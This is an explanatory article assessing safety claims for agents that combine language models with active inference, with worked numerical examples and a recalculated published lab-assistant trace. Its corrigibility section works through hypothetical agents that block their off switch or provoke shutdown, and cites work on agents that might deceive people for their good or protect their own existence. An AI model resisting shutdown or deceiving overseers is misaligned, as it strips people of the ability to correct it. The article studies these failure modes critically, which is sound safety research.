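# Safety claims for agents that combine language models with active inference

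## How an active inference agent works and where a language model fits in

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience with the work of Karl Friston, and engineers now also use it to build artificial agents. An active inference agent keeps probabilistic beliefs about the parts of the world it cannot see, updates them as observations arrive, and picks actions that it expects to be informative or to bring about outcomes it prefers. Since 2024 or so, several groups have put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, inside these agents. Some researchers argue that the combination (a hybrid, for short) is safer by design than an agent that learns to maximise a reward. Their argument depends on details of how these agents work, most of which are ordinary probability under unusual names.

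### Hidden states, observations and four tables

The standard version of active inference divides time into steps and assumes the world is in one of a finite number of states at each step. The agent can't see the actual state, called the hidden state, and must infer it from the observations it receives. For example, a greenhouse controller may need to know whether the soil is dry or moist, but have only a sensor that reads "dry" or "moist" and is right 90% of the time. At each step, the controller can water or wait. An active inference agent needs four tables of probabilities to do this, labeled A, B, C and D. The definitions below follow *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (2026), but the greenhouse numbers are invented.

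| Part | What it holds | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | How probable each observation is in each hidden state | The sensor reads correctly with probability 0.9 |
| B | How probable each next state is, given the present state and the action | Watering leaves the soil moist with probability 0.95; waiting changes nothing |
| C | The preference distribution over outcomes | A "moist" reading 0.8, a "dry" reading 0.2 |
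| D | Beliefs before any observation | Dry 0.5, moist 0.5 |

A, B and D make up the generative model, the agent's account of how hidden states change and produce observations. Here, as in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), "belief" means a probability distribution over some variable, not belief in the everyday sense.

C has the form of a forecast but serves as a goal, so a higher probability in C means "more wanted". Da Costa and colleagues treat this almost literally. They build an optimism bias into the agent's model, so that it rates preferred sensations as more likely, and the agent then acts to make the forecast come true. In *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) keep C separate from the generative model and treat it as something the designer gives the agent. Their convention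 is easier to reason about because it lets an engineer change what the agent prefers without changing what it expects.

Designers also have to decide whether to define the preferences as a distribution over states or over observations (*Prior preferences in active inference agents*, 2025). The greenhouse table sets preferences over readings, so a sensor jammed on "moist" would count as a success even if the plants were dying. Preferences over soil states would avoid that problem, but the agent would still have to infer the soil's state from the readings.

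### Updating beliefs: variational free energy

Suppose the first reading is "dry". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of that reading in that state, then rescales the products to sum to one. For dry soil the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for moist soil it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After rescaling, the controller's belief that the soil is dry is 0.9.

With two states there is nothing more to do. With thousands of interacting states the exact sum becomes too expensive, so active inference turns updating into a search. It looks for the belief $q(s)$ that has the lowest variational free energy:

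$$F(q,o) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln p(o \mid s)\big]$$

Here $p(s)$ is the prior belief and $p(o \mid s)$ comes from A. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}$ means an average weighted by the belief $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. The formula therefore favors beliefs that stay close to the prior and explain the sensor reading well.

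Three candidate beliefs show the trade-off. If the controller ignores the reading and stays at 0.5, F is 1.20. If it moves to 0.9, the answer given by Bayes' rule, F reaches its minimum of 0.69. If it jumps to 0.99 for dry soil, F is 0.76, because this belief explains the reading slightly better than 0.9 does but moves further from the prior than one fallible reading justifies. van Oostrum and colleagues show why the minimum falls at the Bayesian answer. F equals the surprise of the observation, $-\ln p(o)$, plus the divergence between the candidate belief and the exact Bayesian answer under the agent's own model. F therefore never drops below the surprise, and equals it only when the two match. According to *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), a surprising observation moves the belief partway, by an amount that depends on how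 much confidence the model assigns to the observation and to the prior.

### Scoring plans: expected free energy

The controller now has to choose what to do. Active inference calls a candidate sequence of actions a policy (in reinforcement learning the word means something else) and gives each policy a score, the expected free energy or G. Lower is better. The observations that would follow a policy have not happened yet, so the score averages over the ones the agent predicts:

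$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]$$

The divergence inside the brackets measures how much a future observation would change the agent's beliefs, and its average is the information gain. The other average is the expected log preference, which measures how well the predicted observations fit C. A policy scores well if the agent expects it to provide information, preferred outcomes, or both.

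The same quantity has another common form:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\Big[H\big[p(o\mid s)\big]\Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p_C(o)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Its average here is the ambiguity, which is how unsure the agent would still be about its observations if it knew the true state. The divergence is the risk, which measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts are from the outcomes it prefers. The two forms agree because information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Substituting this into the information-gain form gives the ambiguity plus a term that combines the entropy of the predicted observations with the log preferences, and that term is the risk. This step assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference. If its beliefs are approximate, the two forms can differ.

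In the greenhouse, watering should leave the soil moist with probability 0.95, which makes a "moist" reading 86 per cent likely. Waiting leaves the belief at 0.9 for dry soil, and a "moist" reading is then only 18 per cent likely. The scores, in natural-log units, come out like this:

| Policy | Information gain | Expected log preference | Ambiguity | Risk | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.080 | −0.417 | 0.325 | 0.012 | 0.337 |
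| Wait | 0.146 | −1.360 | 0.325 | 0.889 | 1.214 |

Watering scores much better than waiting, even though waiting is more informative. After watering, the controller is already fairly sure about the soil, so another reading adds less information. If C were flat, with both readings equally preferred, the controller would wait. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) proves the general result that minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising information gain when preferences do not distinguish between observations. Even a slight preference can change the decision. In this example, the controller switches from waiting to watering when C gives the "moist" reading a probability of about 0.52.

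*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) describes the preference as functioning like a reward and the information gain like an exploration bonus, the extra reward that designers of reinforcement learning systems add to make an agent try new things. Those designers have to choose a weight for the bonus. Active inference has no separate weight, but someone still has to set the scale of the preferences, which determines how much the information gain counts relative to them.

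Even watering carries some risk (0.012 in the table) because it would produce "moist" readings more often than the 80 per cent in C. This shows the difference between matching a preference distribution and maximising it.

### Acting, and going round again

An active inference agent usually draws a policy at random, favouring those with lower scores. In the version that van Oostrum and colleagues describe, the probabilities are proportional to $e^{-G}$, and the agent carries out only the first action before planning again. The greenhouse controller would water with probability 0.71 and wait with probability 0.29. Many implementations multiply G by a number called the precision, and a higher precision makes the draw less random. With a precision of 8, the controller would water 99.9 per cent of the time.

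If the controller waters, the prediction from B, 0.95 for moist soil, becomes the prior for the next reading. A "moist" reading raises the belief to 0.994. A "dry" reading lowers it to 0.68, so the controller would still consider the soil more likely moist than not and would attribute the reading mainly to a bad sensor. If the valve had stuck, that conclusion would be wrong, partly because of B. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes the agent as acting on beliefs about the future and using observations only to correct those beliefs.

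van Oostrum and colleagues work through a slightly larger case in which the information term does more of the work. An agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a loss in the other. It gives each arrangement a probability of one half, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which is true. With two moves to plan, there are sixteen policies. Adding up their published probabilities, the agent heads for the cue with probability 0.30, for either given arm with probability 0.27, and stays put with probability 0.15. Once it has seen the cue, its belief is certain, information gain falls to zero, and the preference alone sends it to the correct arm. Looking first is thus the most likely opening move, but more than half the time this agent walks straight into an arm. Entering an arm is itself a good way of finding out where the reward is (the outcome is 98 per cent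 reliable), and the information term does not care what the lesson costs. Only C can discourage an expensive experiment, and the preferences in this example are mild.

The agent can update A, B and D from experience. It usually does this by keeping a running count for each entry and adding to the counts in proportion to its beliefs. After the first "dry" reading, the controller would add 0.9 to its count of dry readings from dry soil and 0.1 to its count of dry readings from moist soil. C generally stays as the designer wrote it.

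### What a language model is

Filling in the tables is the hard part. The tables for a greenhouse need only a handful of numbers, but an agent that books travel or edits software would need enormous ones, and nobody has written down the probabilities that make up human common sense. Language models look like a solution because they have absorbed much of that common sense from text.

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, describe models with billions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the parameters until the network predicts the next token well, and the model writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. It computes each prediction by arithmetic on long lists of numbers.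 No entry in these lists has a label such as "probability that the soil is dry", as an entry in D does, and any one answer depends on a vast number of parameters at once. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the arithmetic is doing. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, acknowledges their progress but cites the computing power required, the complexity of the analysis and doubts about whether it will scale. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities.) Without interpretability tools, people have to infer a model's beliefs and goals from its behaviour.

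### Numbers around the model, or sentences all the way through

Builders of hybrids have put the language model in two different places. In the first, which may be called the numerical design, the beliefs, preferences and scores are numbers in an ordinary program, which calls the language model for specific tasks. If a gardener leaves a note saying that the leaves are drooping, the language model might estimate how likely such a note is when the soil is dry and how likely it is when the soil is moist. The program uses these two estimates in place of the sensor's 0.9 and 0.1 and does the rest of the calculation itself.

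*Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (Prakki, 2024) describes a system of this kind. An active inference agent chooses which prompt to give a research assistant made of language models, or which web search to run. The hidden states are 33 prompt combinations, 11 search states and 3 levels of information. The agent's observations are grades from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which scores the results for qualities such as accuracy and relevance on an eleven-point scale. D is uniform. A also starts uniform, because the agent doesn't yet know which prompts work, but the agent learns fast. Under the stated update rule, if the agent is sure which prompt is in use, a single grade raises the predicted probability of seeing that grade again from 9 per cent to 84 per cent.

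In C, Prakki gives "no information" a value of −32, "basic information" 8 and "detailed information" 64. The gap between worst and best is 96 units on the natural-log scale of expected free energy, while going from complete ignorance to complete certainty about all three hidden factors is worth about 7. Expected free energy also rewards the agent for learning about A and B. Whether this balance is sensible is debatable, but anyone can find the numbers and compare them.

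Other numerical hybrids use the language model in other ways. Jain and Krishnamurthy use it as a sensor that turns long texts into a few simple readings, while a separate Bayesian program updates the belief and picks the action. Their method is closely related to active inference but is not an instance of it. In *Free-Energy-Driven LLM Agent for Modeling Information Exploration in Web Media*, the language model serves as the belief module inside a model of how people browse. Dutta and colleagues use the loop to decide whether an AI assistant should ask a question, look something up or get on with the task. They separate what the agent currently believes about the task, what each question could reveal, and which final outcomes matter. When a question's only benefit is information, their rule has the agent ask it if the expected gain exceeds the question's cost times a weight that the designer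 sets.

The term "expected free energy" can refer to different formulas. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which uses it to choose a language model's moves in conversation, replaces information gain with the uncertainty the agent expects to have left afterwards. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the term it drops hardly varies between actions. That may well hold for conversation, but it would fail in the greenhouse, because watering by itself makes the soil's state more certain.

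The all-language design has no such program. In Wen's framework, A, B, C and D are all sentences. B might include a statement that the "rotate" operation turns a pattern by 90 degrees and keeps its structure. One example for C is "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases." The language model writes and revises these sentences and evaluates both free energies in words. To rank plans, it assesses them once in terms of information gain and preferences and once in terms of ambiguity and risk, repeating the process until the two verdicts agree. The two forms agree by algebra when calculated with numbers, but agreement between written verdicts shows that the model has been consistent, which is a weaker check because the same model wrote both.

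Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, sketches a similar agent, in which the model suggests possible states and plans, then picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy "expressed in language". The paper presents the architecture as a vision and leaves the details of the computation to later research. Wen favors sentences over exact numbers, arguing that large numerical tables are no easier to read than the weights of a neural network and take an expert to design.

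Some systems fall in between. The agent in *Align While Search* (2025) keeps its general hypotheses about its surroundings as text, which a language model revises after each real or imagined observation. The agent then converts the text into a probability for each place it might search, and the scoring from then on is numerical.

What a person can check depends on the language model's role in the agent. With a numerical hybrid, an inspector can look up the 0.9, redo the sums and confirm that they lead to watering, but cannot see why the language model supplied 0.9. An all-language hybrid can be read without any mathematics, but the inspector cannot check its choice of plan by redoing the sums, because the step from its sentences to that choice happens inside the language model.

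### The four claims

Proponents make four claims about why a hybrid should be safer. The first is that its preferences are explicit, because they are written in C, where people can read and correct them. The second is that the agent tracks its uncertainty and gathers information before acting when it does not know enough. The third is that its goals are bounded, because an agent that minimises expected free energy has no unbounded reward to maximise and so will stop when further effort is not worthwhile. The fourth is that people can inspect the agent's beliefs, and so can catch a mistake or a bad plan before the agent acts on it.

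## What proponents claim and how they argue for it

The argument that hybrids are safer comes mostly from position papers, which argue for a design without building or testing it. Such papers can show that a design is coherent and what would follow if its assumptions were true, but not that the assumptions are true. The most detailed case is the August 2025 framework paper by Wen, a researcher at IBM who proposed the all-language design. Most other proponents write about active inference agents in general and give the language model a small part or none, so their conclusions may not apply to hybrids.

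### Wen's framework, step by step

Wen objects that with current AI systems, people may discover a bad goal only after it has caused trouble, and proposes an agent written in sentences instead. To show what language can do, Wen compares two ways of teaching a card game in which the player must work out a hidden sorting rule. Monkeys need about a year of training with rewards, while people need a short explanation. Reinforcement learning resembles the monkeys' training, and Wen hopes that language will let people tell a machine directly what they want. The comparison illustrates well how quickly language can convey an instruction, but it is less helpful for judging whether the listener will follow it, since people can understand an instruction and still ignore it.

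The first safeguard is to keep beliefs and preferences in separate sentences, so that an overseer can rewrite a goal without changing the agent's beliefs. In a network that learns everything from reward, the same parameters encode both.

Human values then form the outermost layer of a hierarchy in which each agent passes preferences to the agents below it and receives reports of prediction errors from them. Every preference comes with a precision, meaning the sender's confidence in it. A high precision makes the preference a firm order, while a low one leaves the subordinate room to respond to new evidence. Wen would also write fixed safety constraints into the prompts from the start.

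However, the same paper also lets agents learn preferences from the environment. When prediction errors persist, a high-level "creator agent" makes new agents with different preferences and initial beliefs. Wen's example changes only a belief (that a puzzle's transformations never change the number of objects), but the rule also covers preferences. Wen states that inherited preferences remain consistent with human values but describes no check to keep them so. *The Missing Reward* goes further. Other researchers have proposed using human guidance to adapt an agent's rewards, and Wen wants to "internalize this process entirely". It is hard to see how an agent could both take its goals from people and form them by itself. Wen acknowledges that agents with their own objectives raise alignment concerns, and recommends staged deployment with monitoring.

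The third safeguard is containment. Wen puts each agent inside a Markov blanket, the set of variables through which the agent and its surroundings influence each other. An error in a lower agent supposedly cannot cross the blanket without approval from above, and several agents can check an important decision in parallel. But a Markov blanket only describes statistical dependence. Once the boundary variables are known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. A false report is itself a boundary variable, so it crosses as easily as a true one. Containment therefore depends entirely on the approval rule, which works only if the approver can recognise the error. Parallel checks have a similar weakness. If each of three checkers misses a certain error 10 per cent of the time, all three miss it once in a thousand cases when they fail independently, but could miss it once in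 ten if they are copies of one language model with the same blind spot.

The last safeguard limits deliberation. Wen expects agents to plan carefully when observations conflict, carry on when the observations agree, and rely on habit when a task resembles an old one. In one imagined case, an agent has spent 15 minutes and a million tokens on a puzzle and decides to return to it later. Wen expects the system to learn such limits, but a designer could enforce a token budget with a few lines of ordinary code, which would be more dependable and would not involve active inference.

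Wen is candid that all this is hypothetical and names four things that could go wrong:

- Reasoning in natural language may create so many combinations that the cost cancels the safety benefits, and it makes debugging harder.
- Language may not make the system transparent, because studies of the inner workings of language models challenge that assumption.
- Evolutionary pressure in real use may open up dangerous forms of optimisation, which would call for monitoring and fail-safes.
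- The hierarchy may develop bottlenecks as the number of agents grows, which would harm both performance and safety.

The second caveat is the most serious, because Wen criticises a rival approach, Constitutional AI, for the same problem. Constitutional AI trains a language model to follow written principles, and Wen warns that the model may learn to produce "safe-sounding" text that has no connection with its behaviour. Wen argues that active inference does better because its variational mathematics gives "stronger theoretical guarantees". But that mathematics describes how an agent updates its beliefs. It does not guarantee that a language model acts on a sentence in C, so Wen's design could fail in the same way.

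Wen separately warns that outsiders could exploit or manipulate readable beliefs. Wen suggests access controls and encryption, though these would reduce the number of people who could inspect the beliefs.

### Explanations that depend on numbers

Wen rejected large numerical tables as opaque, but other proponents think those tables make an agent explainable. Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, point out that the factors in a generative model carry labels, so a person fluent in these models can read each factor's contribution off the model's structure. They write that, at one level, committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem".

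Albarracin and colleagues also want the agent to explain itself, and propose three layers. The bottom layer chooses actions, the middle one controls attention by treating the bottom layer's conclusions as data, and the top one tracks where attention is going. A language model then puts the result into everyday words but has no part in the decision. They themselves class language models as black boxes. Several of them worked at VERSES, which develops active inference systems and supported the paper's publication. That is a reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

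Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, build on the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that an action is intentional when the agent's beliefs and desires cause it. They find the same pattern in the steps that lead an active inference agent from beliefs and preferences to an action, and call it the "agentic action chain". An observer who can recover each step can explain the action. If the agent does something strange, they argue, the cause must be mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, never the decision rule.

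Being able to trace this chain is useful for diagnosis because it gives an engineer a short list of places to look. It is a weaker argument for safety, since an agent with harmful preferences and accurate beliefs would pass every test that Wilson and colleagues set for agency, and its chain would be fully traceable. Their demonstration uses a small maze with hand-set numbers and no language model.

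Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, where they call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". They give three main reasons. First, a person can explain all of the agent's behaviour as a mixture of exploring and pursuing goals under a world model. Second, the user can write the agent's goals into that model. Third, expected free energy makes the agent averse to risk, which they consider crucial where mistakes could be catastrophic, as in robot-assisted surgery.

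According to a result in the same paper, any reinforcement learning agent that meets the paper's assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. If so, a dangerous reinforcement learning agent has an equally dangerous active inference counterpart, and being an active inference agent cannot be what makes an agent safe. The safety would have to come from making the models explicit, which the counterpart's models are not. Da Costa and colleagues also leave open which representations a highly intelligent agent would need, so the result does not show how to write the explicit models.

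They also concede that small changes to the rewards in a simple maze make a reward-maximising agent just as cautious, but they reply that nobody knows the right adjustments in a complicated environment. That is true, but whoever specifies the active inference agent's preferences (C) has to choose numbers too.

Wen contrasts active inference with reinforcement learning, where an agent can exploit flaws in its reward, but Dutta and colleagues, who build hybrids themselves, say that a sharp separation between the two approaches "would be misleading". They cite work by Beren Millidge and co-authors showing that active inference differs from control-as-inference, a probabilistic version of reinforcement learning, mainly in how goals enter the model. On that view, a flaw in C should worry people about as much as a flaw in a reward.

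The disagreement over numbers is partly about model size. Anyone can read the greenhouse controller's four tables, but ten hidden factors with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. Even if the designer breaks the tables into smaller pieces, somebody has to know what each factor stands for. Wilson and colleagues accept this when they say that explanations improve if every variable matches one meaningful feature of the environment. If an action is explainable because an auditor can redo the sums, replacing the sums with sentences gives up that explanation, so defenders of hybrids still need a separate argument for the sentences.

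### What each claim assumes

No proponent presents the four claims as formal arguments. The table reconstructs the arguments from the papers and separates their assumptions about active inference from those about the language model.

| Claim | Premises about active inference | Premises about the language model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit preferences | The agent ranks plans by how well the predicted outcomes fit C. Designers can express what people want in C. | The model reads the sentences in C as their authors meant them, and they govern its choice of plan. | People can read and correct what the hybrid pursues. |
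| Tracked uncertainty | Bayes' rule updates beliefs, and G rewards plans that settle open questions. The hidden states cover the possibilities that matter. | The model's stated probabilities match how often things happen (calibration). | The hybrid looks or asks before acting on a guess. |
| Bounded goals | G has a lowest value, and the cost of more effort counts in the comparison. | The model judges the remaining benefit and cost well, and acts on that judgement. | The hybrid stops when more effort is not worthwhile. |
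| Inspectable beliefs | Each action follows from recorded beliefs and preferences by a known calculation. | The beliefs that the model writes down are the ones that lead to its action. | People can catch a mistake or a bad plan in time. |

The proponents argue mainly for the second column. Their argument is nearly enough for a small numerical agent, because it has no language model and its program enforces the link between a number and a choice. With a flat C, for instance, the greenhouse controller waits instead of watering. By contrast, a sentence in C is part of a prompt, and the language model may follow it, misread it or give it little weight. *The Missing Reward* and the framework paper both assume, without argument, that the numerical property carries over to sentences. That assumption needs support, because *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) distinguishes between a model's representing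 a safety constraint and that constraint's having causal authority over what the model does.

To connect language models with active inference's treatment of uncertainty, Wen cites research by Xie and colleagues and by Müller and colleagues suggesting that transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, carry out something close to Bayesian inference. Xie and colleagues found that a model can infer a hidden concept from the examples in its prompt, provided the examples distinguish the concepts well enough. Müller and colleagues showed that transformers can approximate complicated posterior distributions. These findings are decent evidence that Bayesian updating can happen inside a transformer, but not evidence that the network's stated confidence matches the result or that it can compute an expected free energy in words.

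Wen also admits that language models make reasoning errors, citing accuracies of 60 to 80 per cent on difficult benchmarks. Newer models score higher, as Wen expected. Better reasoning should support the premise about calibration, but it gives less support to the premise that a written preference governs the choice, because a very capable model could state a preference correctly and still act on something else.

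In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) supplement the claim about uncertainty with an argument about caution. The risk term in G heavily penalises plans that are likely to lead to outcomes to which C assigns very little probability. The agent also tries to reduce ambiguity, so an assistant given an unclear request might first ask what the user means.

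The agent is cautious, but the designer's numbers determine how cautious. Suppose a watering plan has a 5 per cent chance of bursting a pipe. If C gives a burst pipe a probability of one in a million, that outcome adds 0.54 to the plan's risk. At one in a thousand it adds 0.20, and at 5 per cent it adds nothing, because the plan's chance of bursting a pipe then matches the probability in C. If the designer never thought of pipes, they will be missing from both the hidden states and C, and the agent cannot be careful about them.

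For bounded goals, Wen argues that an agent minimising expected free energy (G) works within an implicit budget, because an action's value must exceed the information and energy it uses. But the formula for G has no term for the resources used in thinking, so the greenhouse controller could deliberate for a week without its scores getting worse. A designer can add a penalty, as Dutta and colleagues do for questions, but how well the budget works then depends on the weight the designer picks.

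The premises in the third column matter less for a numerical hybrid, because a program still enforces the link between C and the choice. The program will nevertheless calculate the wrong answer if it is given a bad estimate. In an all-language hybrid, every premise in the column has to hold.

### Does minimising surprise make an agent accept correction?

Wen also claims that the drive to minimise surprise "promotes corrigibility", but gives no derivation. Under the standard definition, from Soares and colleagues (2015) and quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a corrigible system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences.

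The claim is most plausible for a correction that has already happened. An unexpected correction raises variational free energy, and the agent lowers it by revising its beliefs. But the agent may learn only that the operator tends to interfere. Its prior preferences (C) stay the same, and it can plan around the operator next time.

Active inference agents plan using expected free energy, where an outcome is "surprising" if it is unlikely under the agent's preferences. As Da Costa and colleagues explained in their 2020 synthesis, an agent avoids surprise by bringing about the outcomes it prefers. Whether a shutdown counts as surprising therefore depends on C, the part of the model that encodes those preferences.

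Suppose the greenhouse controller can either leave its off switch alone or block it. The operator might shut it down before it finishes if it leaves the switch alone, but it is certain to finish if it blocks the switch. The controller observes the outcome directly, so there is no ambiguity and G equals the risk. The table gives the scores for three invented preference distributions, and lower is better.

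| Preference distribution C | Leave the switch, 20% chance of shutdown | Leave the switch, 60% chance of shutdown | Block the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 0.99, shut down 0.01 | 0.43 | 2.09 | 0.01 |
| Finished 0.80, shut down 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Finished with the switch working 0.90, shut down 0.099, switch blocked 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 6.91 |

With the first distribution, the agent blocks the switch in both cases. A designer thinking only about the plants might write this C, and minimising surprise then makes the agent resist correction. With the second distribution, which seems more permissive about shutdown, the agent accepts a 20 per cent chance of shutdown but blocks the switch at 60 per cent, when the operator is probably most worried.

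The second agent would also act to raise the chance of shutdown if it were too low, because the agent is matching a distribution. If the operator had only a 2 per cent chance of shutting it down, leaving things alone would score 0.15, while provoking the operator until the chance rose to 20 per cent would score zero, which is better. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that this difficulty is widespread. They show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even at some loss to themselves.

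The third distribution works much better because it assigns a very low probability to a blocked switch, whatever else happens. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* achieves something similar more rigorously. It weights deference to people and access to the switch so far above the agent's task that success at the task cannot make up for a loss of either, and it proves that the design is corrigible in a formal shutdown game. In both Nayebi's design and the third row, someone has written acceptance of correction into the agent's preferences. The agent then accepts correction by minimising surprise, the same process that led it to resist in the first row.

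Corrections to C are even harder. An agent scores its plans by its present preferences, so it will rate an edit badly if the edit would lead to outcomes that score poorly under those preferences. Wilson and colleagues argue that, as agents gain more control over their surroundings, external constraints lose their effect and people have to govern the agents by adjusting their preferences, but this works only if the agents allow the adjustment.

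Uncertainty about what people want may be another route to corrigibility. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's objective is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is. If the human judges well, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the human will stop the bad actions and permit the good ones.

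Suppose, for illustration, that the robot gives its action a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting for a human who never errs is worth 7. If the human sometimes errs, waiting remains better until the error rate reaches 30 per cent. If the robot is instead 99 per cent sure that its action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth at most 9.9, so the robot does better to bypass the human if the error rate is above 1 per cent.

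An active inference agent could have this reason to defer, but only if its designer built it in. The designer would have to include what the human wants among the hidden states, set A so that the human's decision is evidence about it, and set C to favour the human's benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot models the human as just another random process, waiting never beats the better of acting and switching itself off. The controller in the table modelled its operator that way.

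Information gain also creates a problem, because it encourages the agent to find out what the human wants, and each answer reduces the uncertainty that gave the agent a reason to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. An agent that is confident but wrong has the least reason to let people stop it, even though that is when they most need to.

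The Alignment Forum post *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* is more pessimistic than Wen. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The post equates this tendency with minimising expected free energy over an indefinite future, arguing that the agent can always improve by planning further ahead and executing its plans better. It adds that such an agent might put this drive above the preferences people gave it. The equivalence is more a suggestion than a proof and relies on a very long planning horizon. The controller in the first row blocked its switch without a long horizon or a drive for self-preservation.

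Perhaps the best version of Wen's claim has the agent minimise people's surprise instead of its own. In their paper on alignment, Da Costa and colleagues define harm to a person as surprise under that person's own model of the world. Disobeying people's orders would usually surprise them, so an agent that minimised their surprise could learn to obey. The proposal is conceptual, and they say that agents able to model people in this way have yet to be developed. They also acknowledge that such an agent would do what makes people better off even when explicitly ordered otherwise, might deceive people for their own good, and might learn to protect its own existence so that it can go on helping. They suggest limiting what these agents can do until the agents understand what benefits people.

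## A published example recalculated, and what happens when preferences are wrong

Arguments for hybrids rarely include numbers, but an appendix to *The Missing Reward* (August 2025) does. In it, Wen follows an imaginary laboratory assistant through one decision to show how safety preferences in C lead to careful behaviour. Wen calls this an execution trace, but it is an illustration, not the log of a running system. It is still worth recalculating because the numbers let readers check the claim about explicit preferences.

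### The laboratory assistant

The assistant is preparing an enzyme assay, a test of how active an enzyme is, and has to keep the solution at the right pH. (pH measures acidity: 7 is neutral, and lower numbers are more acidic.) All four parts of its model are sentences. According to A, an indicator turns yellow below pH 7, and a detector goes off if liquid touches the bench. According to B, each microlitre of sodium hydroxide, a corrosive base, raises the pH by about 0.2. D gives a confidence of 0.85 to the belief that the pH is 7.4, which suits the enzyme. C holds five preferences, each with a "confidence weight":

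- 0.95: no corrosive reagent touches the bench or the researcher
- 0.90: the enzyme keeps more than 90 per cent of its activity
- 0.85: the assay finishes within 30 minutes
- 0.80: little reagent goes to waste
- 0.75: the assistant keeps a detailed log

The camera then detects, with confidence 0.95, that the indicator is yellow. This is unexpected, so variational free energy rises from 0.5 to 3.2, and the assistant raises its belief that the solution is acidic to 0.94. It considers four plans. The figures below are Wen's, except for the last column, which was calculated using Wen's formula.

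| Plan | Information gain | Preference alignment | Risk | Wen's score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the pH, then add base carefully | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| Add 10 microlitres of base at once | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Ask a person for help | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| Discard the solution and start again | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.51 |

Lower scores are better, so the assistant measures the pH first. The probe reads 6.2, which calls for six microlitres of base. The assistant adds them at one microlitre per second from five millimetres above the surface, then mixes gently. The pH settles at 7.38, the spill detector does not go off, and only four minutes have passed. Adding 10 microlitres at once would have overshot to about 8.2. The assistant therefore chose well in this example, but the author made up the outcome.

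### Checking the arithmetic

Bayes' rule gives the published belief of 0.94 under two assumptions. Wen puts the probability of a yellow indicator at 0.01 when the pH is 7.4 but gives no figure for an acidic solution. The first assumption is that this missing figure is 0.95, the same as the camera's confidence. The second is that the assistant's remaining 0.15 of belief was all on acid. The weights are then 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.1425 for acid and 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0085 for pH 7.4, so the belief in acid is 0.1425 / (0.1425 + 0.0085) ≈ 0.94.

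Other entries in the trace fit the calculation less well. At the end, the assistant raises its estimate of how often solutions turn acidic from 5 per cent to 15 per cent. But if it had started from 5 per cent, the yellow indicator would have raised its probability that the solution was acidic only to 0.83, not 0.94. With the numbers that give 0.94, variational free energy would be 3.9 before the update and 1.9 after it, but Wen gives 3.2. Neither discrepancy would change the decision.

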